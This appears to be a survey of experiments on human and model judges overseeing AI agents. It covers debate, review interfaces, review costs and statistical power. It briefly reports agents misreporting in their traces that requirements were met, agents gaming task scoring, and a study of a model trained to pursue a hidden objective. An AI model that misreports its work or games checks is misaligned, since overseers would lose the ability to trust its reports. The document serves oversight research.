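People assisted by AI often fail to beat the model alone. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. According to the summary by Recchia and colleagues, people working with AI did significantly worse on average than whichever of the two did better alone. The experiments from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall difference.

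Combinations of people and AI tended to do worse on decisions and better on creating content, and judging an AI's work is a decision. The combination usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the people, but it outperformed both when the people were better.

AI assistance can produce large gains over unaided people, such as the 16 points in the first Recchia experiment. Assisted people usually show no gain, or a loss, compared with the better of the person alone and the model alone. An oversight study that gives both conditions the AI's answer falls between these cases, and a gain of a few points would be a good result.

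### Judging the work of a computer-use agent

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), from Microsoft Research, is the closest experiment to the review of long agent episodes. It studied Magentic-UI, whose agent can browse the web, run code and work with files. The system shows its user a trace, a record of the agent's plan, reasoning, actions and screenshots. The paper reports three studies with 12 people each, all employees of a large technology company.

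In the first study, participants gave the agent tasks and checked the results. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts produced a wrong answer. In six cases, the agent had estimated a youth ticket price that it could not find, and only three of the six participants noticed.

The second study compared three ways to summarise a finished episode: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a written summary with links to the evidence, and a checklist of the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. Out of 35 judgments for each format, judges were right on 20 (57%) with the flowchart, 22 (63%) with the written summary and 27 (77%) with the checklist.

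The checklist led the flowchart by 20 points, but a comparison with 35 judgments on each side can reliably detect only differences of about 30 points or more. Each summary also came with its own set of tasks, so the checklist may have had easier ones.

The researchers then built an interface around the checklist and tested it against the ordinary trace. The interface marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted, and linked it to the relevant text and screenshots. Each participant judged eight finished episodes, four in each condition. The agent had answered correctly in two of the four episodes in each condition. Participants had a soft limit of five minutes per episode and could use a web browser. They said whether the result was correct and rated their confidence from 1 to 7.

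Judges were right 72.9% of the time with the ordinary trace and 77.1% with the new interface. Each condition had 48 judgments, so the gain was two more correct judgments (37 against 35).

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report the gain as a Hedges' g of 0.18, with a 95% interval from −0.52 to 0.94. They appear to have divided by the standard deviation of participants' average scores, which is about half that of single judgments. Dividing by the standard deviation of single judgments would give a d of about 0.1. In percentage points, the published interval runs from a loss of about 12 to a gain of about 22.

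With a baseline accuracy of 72.9%, the minimum detectable effect is 21 points, which would put accuracy with the new interface at 94%. If the true gain were the observed 4.2 points, a study of this size would detect it only about 8% of the time.

Confirming a gain of 4.2 points with 80% power would take about 1,700 judgments per condition. At four judgments per person in each condition, that is about 425 participants instead of 12. Both calculations assume independent judgments, although all 12 people judged the same eight episodes. The researchers acknowledged their study's low power and therefore reported effect sizes and intervals instead of significance tests.

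### More confidence, but no more faults caught

The counts below of each kind of judgment people made are inferred from the published percentages and average confidence ratings, which are detailed enough to recover them.

| | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty episodes that judges marked as faulty | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct episodes that judges accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
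| Average confidence when accepting a faulty episode | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Average confidence when accepting a correct episode | 5.05 | 4.71 |

The new interface was meant to help judges find errors, but the catch rate, the share of faulty episodes that judges marked as faulty, was 54% both with it and with the ordinary trace. Accuracy rose only because two judges wrongly rejected a correct episode with the ordinary trace and none did with the new interface. With 24 faulty episodes per condition, the sample is too small to rule out a substantial improvement in the catch rate.

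The new interface raised judges' confidence most when they were wrong. Judges who accepted a faulty episode rated their confidence 1.2 points higher with the new interface (g = 0.85, interval 0.01 to 1.88). With the ordinary trace, judges were noticeably less confident when they accepted faulty work than when they accepted correct work. This difference disappeared with the new interface, so a supervisor could no longer have used low confidence to decide which work to check again.

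This evidence is also thin, because it compares 11 judgments with 11 others and the interval barely excludes zero. The interval for confidence across all judgments runs from −1.19 to 2.51. A plausible cause is the row of green check marks beside the requirements. The researchers prepared the annotations by hand and followed the agent's account, so if the agent wrongly reported in its trace that it had met a requirement, the interface marked it as met.

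The study's conclusion that people found errors faster is similarly uncertain. Judges who correctly rejected a faulty episode took 230 seconds on average with the new interface and 271 with the ordinary trace, but the interval for this effect also includes zero. Participants had free access to a browser, and some checked the answer by doing the task themselves, which may have reduced any difference between the conditions.

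### Reviewing web agents with interactive evidence

A second 2026 study of finished episodes, *HANSEL*, found a slightly larger gain. It tested a tool of the same name, which uses a language model to pick out the web pages behind an agent's answer. The tool shows these pages as the agent saw them, with the relevant parts highlighted. In the comparison condition, people saw the answer and links to its sources. Both conditions included a step-by-step record of the agent's actions.

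Fourteen people each checked eight episodes, four in each condition. Half of the agent's answers were wrong. Participants submitted the answer they believed was correct, either the agent's or their own. This is harder than judging the agent's answer right or wrong, because a person could notice an error and still fail to correct it.

Participants submitted the correct answer in 42 of 56 cases (75.0%) without the tool and in 46 of 56 (82.1%) with it. The 7-point gain was not significant (p = 0.29). It was about the same size whether the agent had been right or wrong. When the agent was wrong, accuracy was 60.7% without the tool and 67.9% with it.

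A sample of 56 judgments per condition can detect a gain of about 19 points from a 75% baseline. Detecting a true gain of 7.1 points would take about 520 judgments per condition.

Other outcomes in the same study were easier to measure. People who submitted the correct answer took 130 seconds on average with the tool and 168 without it (p < 0.001). Their confidence rose from 4.8 to 6.1 on a 7-point scale (p < 0.001). Time and confidence vary by degree, so each episode gives more information than a right-or-wrong result.

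The rise in confidence needs the same caution as in the Microsoft study, because some participants accepted the agent's answer after checking that it had taken the expected steps but not whether those steps were correct.

Pooling the two studies gives only a rough check, because they tested different tools and scored people differently. Judges were right in 77 of 104 cases without the new tools and in 83 of 104 with them, a gain of about 6 percentage points. The interval runs from about −6 to +17, so it still includes zero.

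### Questions about an episode instead of a verdict

*AgentGUI* (2026) describes a display for following long agent episodes and reports a significant gain in accuracy in a study of only eight participants. Participants answered 14 or 15 questions about what had happened in an episode, using either the new display or an existing dashboard. Accuracy was 93% with the new display and 80% with the dashboard (p = 0.031).

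The study could detect this gain because each episode produced many answers instead of one verdict. Eight people answered about 116 questions in each condition. If the answers were independent, that would be enough to detect a gain of 12 to 13 points from an 80% baseline, about the size of the observed gain. Answers from the same person about the same episode are probably related, so the smallest detectable gain may be larger.

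However, the questions tested whether people could find information in the record, not whether they could tell that the agent's work was wrong. In the Microsoft studies, participants often understood the agent's process, considered it reasonable and accepted a wrong result. Better comprehension may be necessary for good oversight, but the *AgentGUI* result does not show that it leads to better verdicts.

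### Gains and detectable gains in assisted judging

The table lists the reported gains with minimum detectable effects calculated from the published figures. For the second Recchia experiment, the calculation uses the variation between people's average scores. The calculations for the other rows assume that judgments are independent.

| Study | Judgments per condition (assisted / comparison) | Comparison condition and its accuracy | Reported gain (points) | Detectable gain (points) |
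|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recchia and colleagues, chat with the model | 768 / fixed by design | The model's own answers, 75% | −4 | 4 |
| Recchia and colleagues, opposing arguments before the chat | 384 / 384 | Chat only, 69% | +4 | 9 |
| Recchia and colleagues, research questions | about 2,540 / 2,540 | The model's answer and online research, 74% | −1 | 3 |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | 48 / 48 | Ordinary trace, 73% | +4 | 21 |
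| *HANSEL* | 56 / 56 | Answer, source links and record of steps, 75% | +7 | 19 |
| *AgentGUI*, questions about episodes | about 116 / 116 | Existing dashboard, 80% | +13 | 12 to 13 |

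## Do experiments with model judges show gains of the same size?

Some do. With a language model as judge, debate has raised scores by as much as 16 points in some experiments, made no difference in others, and made the judge worse in a few. The size of the gain depends on the comparison condition, whether the judge lacks information that the debaters have, and which model is the judge. Model judges cost less than human judges, so researchers can collect hundreds of verdicts per condition where a human study collects dozens.

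### Nine sets of questions

Kenton and colleagues ran the broadest early comparison. Their debaters were copies of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and their four judges ranged from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro. The comparison used 128 questions from each of nine sets. In three sets, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not see, while in the other six the judge and debaters had the same material.

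Debate beat consultancy on all nine sets. Its advantage over direct answering, in which the judge model picks an answer without help, was less consistent. When the article was hidden from the judge, debate made three of the four judges more accurate, but all four did better when they could read the article. On the five text-only sets with nothing hidden, GPT-3.5 gained from debate (p = 0.037) and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant gain (p = 0.1). The weakest and strongest judges both did worse with debate than alone.

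Those five sets contain 640 questions. The difference in accuracy between two independent groups of 640 verdicts has a standard error of at most 2.8 points, so the gains that produced these two p-values were at most about 6 and 5 points. From a baseline of 75%, the smallest gain that samples of this size can reliably detect is 6 to 7 points, compared with 13 to 14 points for a single set of 128 questions.

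Kenton and colleagues also let the expert choose its answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro chose correctly on 88% of the questions with a hidden article, and on those questions judges were more accurate with open consultancy than with debate. Debate did better only when the model had chosen wrongly, because judges then caught the error much more often. A method can therefore have lower overall accuracy and still be better at catching mistakes.

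### Debaters trained to win

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a small Llama 3 model to debate copies of itself. They rewarded it for arguments that convinced a model judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo that they had tuned on human verdicts from earlier debate experiments. The test used 433 questions about stories that the judge could not read.

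Judges were right in 77% of debates. The team compared this with three kinds of consultancy:

- In single consultancy, the ordinary kind, accuracy was 68%.
- In ensembled consultancy, the judge scores two separate consultancies, one for each answer, and the team averages the scores. Accuracy was 72%.
- In double consultancy, the judge reads both consultants' arguments side by side, but neither consultant sees the other's. Accuracy was 75%.

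Debate's gain was 9, 5 or 2 points, depending on the comparison. The 9-point gain is close to what people showed on questions from the same collection. Most of it comes from hearing both sides, and only 2 points come from letting the debaters answer each other. Two independent samples of 433 verdicts can reliably detect gains of about 8 points, so one comparison of that size could not reliably detect the 2-point gain.

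Training the debaters raised judge accuracy by 4 points, with a p-value below one in a million. A 4-point difference between two independent samples of 433 verdicts would have a p-value of about 0.16, so the published value must come from a more sensitive test, such as one that uses the same questions across several versions of the debaters.

### A judge who can see the whole answer

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) has the strongest recent result. They compared debate with open consultancy and hid nothing from the judge. One copy of a strong model, the proposer, solved a task and defended its solution. In the debate condition, a second copy, the critic, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged the solution. The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, all with answers that a program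 can check.

Experiments with model judges report gains in macro-F1 rather than accuracy. The F1 score for "wrong" combines the share of answers judged wrong that are wrong with the share of wrong answers that are judged wrong. Macro-F1 averages this score with the equivalent score for "right". If 74% of answers are right, a judge who accepts everything is 74% accurate but has a macro-F1 of about 42%. Macro-F1 is therefore useful for detecting judges who never reject anything, but a one-point gain in macro-F1 is not the same as a one-point gain in accuracy.

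| Debater and judge | Tasks (at most) | Gain over open consultancy (macro-F1 points) | 95% interval | Detectable gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | 976 programming | +14.0 | 10.5 to 17.8 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | 120 logic | +14.0 | 6.1 to 22.7 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, judged by Claude Opus 4.5 | 120 logic | +15.7 | 6.2 to 25.8 | 14 |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | 976 programming | +1.4 | −0.9 to 3.7 | 3 |
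| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | 976 programming | −0.2 | −3.4 to 3.1 | 5 |

Elasky and colleagues calculated detectable gains of 3.3 and 4.6 points for the two pairings that showed no benefit, and interpreted these results as "no gain larger than about 3 to 5 points". The other three detectable gains can be calculated from the published intervals. Even with model judges, an experiment with 120 tasks can reliably detect only gains of at least 12 to 14 points.

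Accuracy gains can be roughly estimated for a related comparison, between judges who saw only the solution and judges who also saw the critic's opening message. Elasky and colleagues published how much that message changed the judges' acceptance of right and wrong solutions. Weighting those changes by the share of tasks each debater can solve gives accuracy changes of about +11, +15 and +17 points for the first three pairings in the table, and about −1 and +2 for the last two.

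The gain also shrank when the comparison condition, consultancy, improved. The original instructions told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and construct its own checks. With simpler instructions, the 14-point gain of the first pairing fell to 7.3 points. With a judge as strong as the debaters, it fell to 3.3. With both changes, it fell to 1.9 and was no longer significant. The debate score stayed between 83% and 85%, while the consultancy score rose from 69% to 82%.

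Elasky and colleagues explain the split between pairings by two conditions. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal give an example in a companion post, *When does debate help a weak judge?* A program had to build a tree whose subtree sizes add up to a given number, but its test for impossible requests was too weak. The judge accepted the program when it saw only the proposer's side. The critic named the true minimum and gave a small failing case, which the judge worked through before rejecting the program.

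In the gpt-oss pairing, a critic correctly pointed out that a program failed when its input was zero. The judge dismissed the objection by citing a special case that the code did not contain. Of that judge's correct verdicts, 82% involved real checking with consultancy, compared with 31% with debate. The two conditions are a plausible explanation, but five pairings are too few to establish a rule.

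### The same debates, read by people and by models

Carro and colleagues gave the debates from their human experiment to eight language models. In one version, the models simply chose between the true and the false statement before and after the debate. In another, a prompt assigned them a true or a false general belief about the topic, to imitate people's prior opinions. The table shows accuracy before and after the debate for the five commercial models.

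| Judge | No assigned belief | Change (points) | Assigned belief | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% → 90.4% | +5.6 | 51.5% → 52.5% | +1.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | +3.0 | 52.5% → 53.8% | +1.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | −0.5 | 50.3% → 60.1% | +9.8 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.8% | −1.5 | 53.8% → 60.9% | +7.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 78.9% | −6.3 | 52.3% → 50.8% | −1.5 |

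Only three of these changes were significant: those for GPT-5.2 without an assigned belief, and for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o with one. None of the three small open models improved significantly. Without an assigned belief, all three got worse, and Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

The study collected over 75,000 model decisions, but these came from more than 40 experiments that reused the same 100 pairs of statements. The published percentages are consistent with 190 to 198 verdicts per model without an assigned belief and 396 with one. If a tenth of the verdicts change, the smallest change that 198 verdicts, each compared before and after, can reliably detect is about 6 points. The true minimum is probably higher, because each pair of statements appears twice.

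Carro and colleagues conclude that debate did not outperform consultancy for Claude Sonnet 4, the only model they tested with both methods. Without an assigned belief, it was right 78.9% of the time after debate and 76.6% after consultancy. If the verdicts were independent, the interval for this 2.4-point gap runs from about −6 to +11 points, which includes the 9-point gap the same study found with people.

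The results are clearer when split by assigned belief. Claude Sonnet 4 was 18 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy when its assigned belief was true, and 13 points less accurate when it was false. Debate pushed the model further towards the belief in its prompt, whether or not it was correct, and the two effects nearly cancelled. Human judges were 10 to 12 points more accurate after debate in both belief groups. However, the two conditions included only 77 people with false beliefs, and the difference between their result and the model's has a p-value of about 0.05.

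### Which gains are plausible

When the judge lacks information and the comparison is ordinary consultancy, a gain of about 9 points is plausible for model judges. The gain shrinks to about 2 points when the judge can read arguments for both answers. When the judge has all the information and the comparison is a consultant that chose its own answer, gains range from zero to 16 points of macro-F1. The largest gains require a critic much better than the judge at finding errors. Researchers retested only one pairing with a better comparison condition, and its gain fell from 14 points to between 2 and 7.

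A study plan that assumes a 15-point gain is therefore optimistic. A 5-point gain is a safer assumption when judges already receive a capable model's answer and reasons, though there may be no gain or a loss.

### Do model judges predict human results?

The best evidence that results transfer between model and human judges comes from questions about texts the judge cannot see. On these questions, debate beats consultancy by about the same margin for both kinds of judge, probably because the debaters supply facts that the judges lack. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most in such cases, and less when it must change a belief the judge already holds.

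The study's own results show that gains can differ between model judges and people. The pooled gain for people was about 10 points, while Claude Sonnet 4 without an assigned belief lost 6, a difference of more than three standard errors. One explanation is that the models already knew most of the answers and had little left to gain. Assigning beliefs removed that advantage, and two of the five commercial models then gained about as much as people did, while the other three barely changed. A researcher could not have known before the experiment which model to trust as a stand-in for people.

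Group decisions also affected human and model judges differently. Majority voting among three judges raised human accuracy by 19 points but Claude Sonnet 4's by only 3, which was not significant. Discussion after the debate did not improve human accuracy, but it raised accuracy by 6 points in panels of seven varied models (p = 0.006).

The model studies agree with one another on the number of rounds, and the effect of extra rounds on model judges is evidently small. Kenton and colleagues found no significant effect when they cut debates from three turns to one. Arnesen and colleagues found one-turn debates as useful as two-turn debates. In the successful pairings of Elasky and colleagues, judges gave the same verdict with and without the later rebuttals in 94% to 99% of cases.

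The human evidence weakly suggests the opposite. The early short debates brought no gain, but they also differed from the later ones in other ways. A direct test with people would need to detect a difference of a few points, which takes many hundreds of judgments per condition. A researcher who drops rebuttals from a human study because of the model results is assuming that people would respond the same way.

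Elasky and colleagues recommend two small-scale checks with models before any large experiment. On a small set of tasks with known answers, researchers can measure whether the critic finds errors better than the judge does alone, then read the transcripts to see whether the judge checks the critic's claims. Researchers could run the same checks before a study with human judges, although nobody has yet shown that they predict human gains. All the tasks in these experiments were single questions or single solutions. Elasky and colleagues name the long action records of coding agents as a next step and caution that their results are not yet evidence about such work.

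## How many long agent episodes can an oversight study afford?

A study that hires specialists to review long agent episodes can usually afford tens of episodes per condition. If each episode gets one four-hour review at $150 an hour, a study with 50 episodes in each of two conditions needs 400 hours of review, which cost $60,000. Much of that cost comes from the length of the episodes. The 96 reviews in the Microsoft study took about five minutes each, or about eight hours in total. At four hours each, they would have taken 384 hours.

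### The cost formula

The cost of the reviews is the product of five numbers:

cost = conditions × episodes per condition × judges per episode × hours per review × hourly rate

In the example, one review costs $600 and the study needs 100 of them. Doubling any of the five numbers doubles the cost, so a second judge for every episode would raise it to $120,000. Researchers with a fixed budget can solve the formula for the number of episodes:

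episodes per condition = budget / (conditions × judges per episode × hours per review × hourly rate)

The table gives the result for a budget of $60,000, two conditions and one judge per episode, rounded down.

| Hours per review | $50 an hour | $150 an hour | $300 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,200 | 400 | 200 |
| 2 | 300 | 100 | 50 |
| 4 | 150 | 50 | 25 |
| 8 | 75 | 25 | 12 |
| 16 | 37 | 12 | 6 |

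With $30,000 per condition, a study can review 100 episodes in each condition if a review costs $300, but only 10 if it costs $3,000. Reviewing 200 episodes in each of two conditions, at four hours per review and $150 per hour, would cost $240,000 and take 1,600 hours, most of a working year for one person.

### How long a review takes

Published review times are shorter than four hours. *Counsel* (2026) is a dataset in which people check the errors that model judges flag in agent episodes. Its annotators spent about 20 minutes on each episode from τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, and about 30 minutes on each episode from the coding benchmark DA-Code.

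*MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) compares the time spent labelling earlier collections of agent episodes. It puts Who&When, a collection of 184 failed episodes, at 84.3 person-hours, or 27.5 person-minutes per episode. It puts TRAIL, whose annotators located the errors within each of 148 episodes, at about 115 person-minutes per episode.

| Episodes | Person-time per episode | Episodes per condition for $60,000 at $150 an hour |
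|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, in *Counsel* | 20 minutes | 600 |
| Who&When | 27.5 minutes | 436 |
| DA-Code, in *Counsel* | 30 minutes | 400 |
| TRAIL | 115 minutes | 104 |
| The assumed long episode | 4 hours | 50 |

The four-hour figure is therefore an extrapolation to longer work than these annotators saw, but reading time alone makes it plausible. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studied failed episodes and dropped seven records longer than 200,000 characters, on the grounds that nobody reads such a record in one pass. At six characters per word and 240 words per minute, a normal speed for prose, 200,000 characters take about two hours and 20 minutes to read. Code and tool output are slower to read, and a judge must also check what the agent claimed.

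Reading only the end of each episode would save time, but reviewers could miss the cause of a failure. In the 95 failed episodes that Wang and colleagues analysed, the median fault occurred 18% of the way through. A language model did the annotation, so the exact figure may be inexact.

Agents can also now do work that takes people much longer than four hours. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task can be, in human working time, for an agent to succeed at it half the time. Its estimate for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. A judge who has four hours to review a 16-hour task has a quarter of the time a person would need to do it.

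### What an hour of judging costs

The assumed $150 an hour is higher than the published rates. *TRACER* (2026), a project on simulating users, paid ten trained annotators 50 yuan (about $7) an hour. They had at least an associate degree and about a year of experience labelling data for AI. Ma and colleagues assumed $20 an hour in their cost comparison. Freelancers in the second Recchia experiment earned the equivalent of $52.50 an hour. At that rate, $60,000 would buy 142 four-hour reviews per condition.

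The right hourly rate for judges depends on whom they are meant to represent. Much research on scalable oversight deliberately uses judges who know less than the AI system, and such studies can pay less. A study of how security engineers check an agent's work must hire security engineers, and $150 an hour is a rough assumption for their pay. None of the published figures covers senior specialists, so they can't be used to check this assumption.

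### Costs outside the formula

The formula counts only the judgments in the final comparison, but researchers also need practice sessions and pilots. In the debate study by Khan and colleagues, the final test accounted for only about a seventh of the judgments collected.

Practising on long episodes adds many hours to a study. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) gave outside annotators 10 practice episodes with known answers before having them label web-browsing episodes. If ten judges each practised on 10 four-hour episodes, practice would take 400 hours and double the judges' total time in the example.

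The researchers must also establish the correct verdict for each episode. Three people labelled each episode in *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark of computer-use episodes, and reviewers then settled disagreements and rechecked the hard cases. This took roughly 800 human hours in total. In the example, if two experts each spent four hours independently labelling each of 100 different episodes, they would also need 800 hours, twice as many as the judges. Researchers can avoid most of this labelling time when a program can score the result, or halve it by showing the same 50 episodes in both conditions.

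### How many episodes researchers have reviewed

Rosset and colleagues had experts at their own organisation label 140 episodes, and outside annotators label another 106, to test automatic verifiers, which are programs that decide whether an agent completed its task. At least two people labelled each episode. Both sets were kept small because expert annotation is expensive. The study did not compare conditions, but an oversight experiment that split each set evenly between two conditions would have 70 episodes per condition from the first set and 53 from the second.

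Some experiments are much smaller because each observation takes days. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic asked four teams to investigate a language model that the company had trained to pursue a hidden objective. Three teams discovered the objective. The fourth, which could query the model but had no access to its internal workings or training data, did not. Although the teams' success matched their level of access perfectly, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.25, the lowest possible when comparing three teams with one.

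Larger collections exist, but they were built under conditions that an oversight experiment could not simply copy. For *LongRCA Bench* (2026), 22 computer science graduate students searched failed episodes for the step that caused the failure, making 1,343 submissions across 1,041 episodes. They already knew the outcome and had summaries from a language model to help them navigate the record. *Failure as a Process* (2026) covers 1,794 coding-agent episodes with more than 63,000 steps and describes purely manual annotation as prohibitively expensive. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the annotations, and two people then checked each failed episode.

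Oversight experiments often test help such as AI summaries. If judges in the comparison condition also receive AI summaries, the study measures the gain over summaries instead of the gain over unaided review.

### Few long tasks have a trustworthy answer

A larger budget doesn't help if there are too few suitable tasks. In January, METR (2026) released a suite of 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Only 31 of them would take a person eight hours or more. METR had measured human completion times for just five of those and used estimates for the other 26. Besides giving oversight researchers a completion time, a successful human attempt shows them that the task is possible and that the scoring program accepts a correct solution.

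METR also removed 15 tasks from the earlier suite and changed 53, generally because a description was confusing, an agent could easily game the scoring, or the scoring program had errors. In an oversight experiment, such a flaw would cause correct judgments to be scored as wrong.

*Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent reanalysis, finds that task lengths are also uncertain. METR averages the times of people who succeeded, and accounting for failed attempts raises the estimated horizons by 28% to 47%. If a researcher sets review time as a share of task length, the review time is uncertain too.

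An oversight experiment also needs both correct and faulty episodes, preferably of the same task, so that judges cannot use the task's difficulty to guess whether an episode is correct. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If an agent's results on the 31 long tasks split the same way, only about 10 of those tasks would supply both kinds of episode.

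Newer agents leave fewer failures to study. In METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), its staff described even the enlarged task suite as nearly saturated, and in May they warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with these tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents further evaluations that METR published in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one open-ended task, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. Such tasks ease the shortage of long work, but the correct answer then depends on expert opinion.

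Experts often disagree about whether an agent succeeded at its task. Rosset and colleagues measured agreement on this question between their outside annotators with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and found values between 0.53 and 0.57. After the annotators saw an automatic verifier's reasoning, they reversed 16.6% of their verdicts, nearly always because the verifier had found a failure they had missed. Rosset and colleagues also rechecked 30 episodes that annotators for another benchmark had labelled as successes and, under their own guidelines, judged 8 to be failures.

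Wrong labels make real gains look smaller. If a share e of the labels is wrong, and these errors are unrelated to the judges' mistakes, the measured difference between two conditions is the true difference multiplied by (1 − 2e). With 10% of labels wrong, a true gain of 10 percentage points appears as 8 points.

Researchers can instead create new tasks whose outcome they control, but this also takes time. Professional annotators for *AgentHorizon* (2026) designed pairs of similar computer tasks and recorded themselves completing them. This took four hours per task, or 3,400 hours for 850 recordings, even though the recordings averaged about 12 minutes. At that rate, creating 50 tasks would take 200 hours before any judge began work, and tasks that occupy an agent for much longer would probably take more time to create.

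### Few experts, and limited attention

Few people can judge long technical episodes. The contractors whom METR hires to time its tasks have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. Even among such experts, a machine-learning engineer may be unable to judge a cybersecurity episode. An expert who has helped to set the correct verdict for an episode also cannot serve as its judge, so labelling an episode leaves fewer experts to judge it.

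Other studies need these experts too. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot that compared two AI models as research assistants, gave each participant eight hours of active working time to make a program run faster. Each participant therefore used as much expert time as two reviews in the example.

METR also limits how much its reviewers read. A full evaluation involves about 1,000 episodes. Automatic and manual checks flag the suspicious ones, which several people then examine. This is a sensible way to find cheating, but judges in an oversight experiment must also review the unflagged episodes, because the experiment has to measure how well the judges do on all episodes.

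Fatigue limits how many hours each expert can usefully contribute. If ten specialists share the 400 hours in the example, each reviews 10 episodes in 40 hours, or two long records a day for a full working week. Five specialists would each need two weeks. Tired judges may skim and miss an early mistake that later steps conceal. If every judge completed the unaided condition first, fatigue would lower accuracy in the assisted condition and could hide a real gain. Alternating the conditions spreads the effect over both. Limiting each judge to one review a day reduces fatigue, but the ten specialists then need two weeks.

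## What is the smallest gain that tens of episodes per condition can detect?

If judges are right 74% of the time without help, a study with 50 episodes per condition can reliably detect gains of about 20 percentage points or more. With 30 episodes, the threshold is about 24 points. With 20, a study could miss the gain even if judges with help were always right. Only one published gain for human judges is large enough to give a study with 50 episodes per condition an 80% chance of detecting it.

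### Detectable gains for 20 to 100 episodes

The table uses the two-proportion formula with 80% power and a two-sided 5% significance level. It assumes that each episode gets one independent judgment and that the two conditions use different episodes. The cost column assumes four-hour reviews at $150 an hour in both conditions.

| Episodes per condition | Detectable gain from a 50% baseline | From 74% | From 90% | Cost of the reviews |
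|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 points | out of reach | out of reach | $24,000 |
| 30 | 33 points | 24 points | out of reach | $36,000 |
| 50 | 27 points | 20 points | out of reach | $60,000 |
| 100 | 19 points | 15 points | 9 points | $120,000 |

A 50% baseline describes judges who can only guess between two answers, and a 90% baseline describes judges who rarely make mistakes. The middle column is the most relevant to reviews of agent work, because judges reached about 74% with human consultants and between 73% and 75% in the two studies of finished agent episodes.

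In the cell for 50 episodes and a 74% baseline, the calculation converges on an accuracy of 94.2% with the new method, so the average of the two accuracies is 84.1%. The significance term is then 1.960 × √0.267 = 1.013, and the power term is 0.842 × √0.247 = 0.418. Their sum, 1.431, divided by √50 gives a minimum detectable gain of 0.202, or 20 points. The new method would have to reduce judges' mistakes from about 13 in 50 episodes to about three.

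Doubling the study from 50 to 100 episodes per condition adds $60,000 to the cost and, with a 74% baseline, lowers the smallest detectable gain by 5 points. That gain would still be larger than the 10-point advantage that debate showed over consultancy.

The table also assumes a single comparison. Researchers who make several often divide the 5% level by the number of tests, to keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 5%. With five comparisons, each test uses a 1% level, and the threshold for 50 episodes rises from 20 points to between 23 and 24. Carro and colleagues ran many tests and found that judges improved from 50.6% to 58.4% on questions related to the debate they had read, but after correction the p-value for this 7.9-point gain was 1.0.

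### An exact check of the smallest samples

The formula treats the number of correct judgments as continuous, which is a poor approximation with only 20 episodes and accuracy near 100%. Fisher's exact test avoids the problem by counting the possible outcomes one by one. Its power can likewise be calculated by adding up the probabilities of all significant results.

From a 50% baseline, the exact test raises the minimum detectable gain from 40 to 42 percentage points with 20 episodes per condition, and from 33 to 36 points with 30. With 50 or 100 episodes, it adds at most 2 points.

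Suppose that each condition has 20 episodes, judges in the comparison condition are right 74% of the time, and assisted judges make no mistakes. Fisher's test then gives a significant result only if the comparison judges make at least five mistakes. They make 5.2 on average, but four or fewer in about 38% of experiments. The power is therefore only 62%, although the method works perfectly. The formula gives 70%.

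The ordinary two-proportion test is more lenient than Fisher's test. It treats four mistakes against none as significant, while Fisher's test gives that result a p-value of 0.11, so the conclusion would depend on which test the researchers had chosen. The two-proportion test's power in this case, calculated over every possible outcome, is 80.4%, which makes the cell marked "out of reach" borderline, though only for a method that never fails.

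With 30 episodes per condition and a 74% baseline, the exact test reaches 80% power only when assisted judges are right 99.7% of the time. That is a gain of about 26 points, so the table's figure of 24 is slightly optimistic. A study of this size can reliably detect a gain only if assisted judging is nearly perfect.

When baseline accuracy is 90%, 50 or fewer episodes per condition are too few to reliably detect any gain. Even if assisted judges were perfect, Fisher's test would detect the difference 4% of the time with 20 episodes, 7% with 30 and 38% with 50. The ordinary test would detect it 75% of the time with 50 episodes. With 100 episodes, both tests can detect a gain of about 9 points, from 90% to 99%.

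### Why better judges leave less to detect

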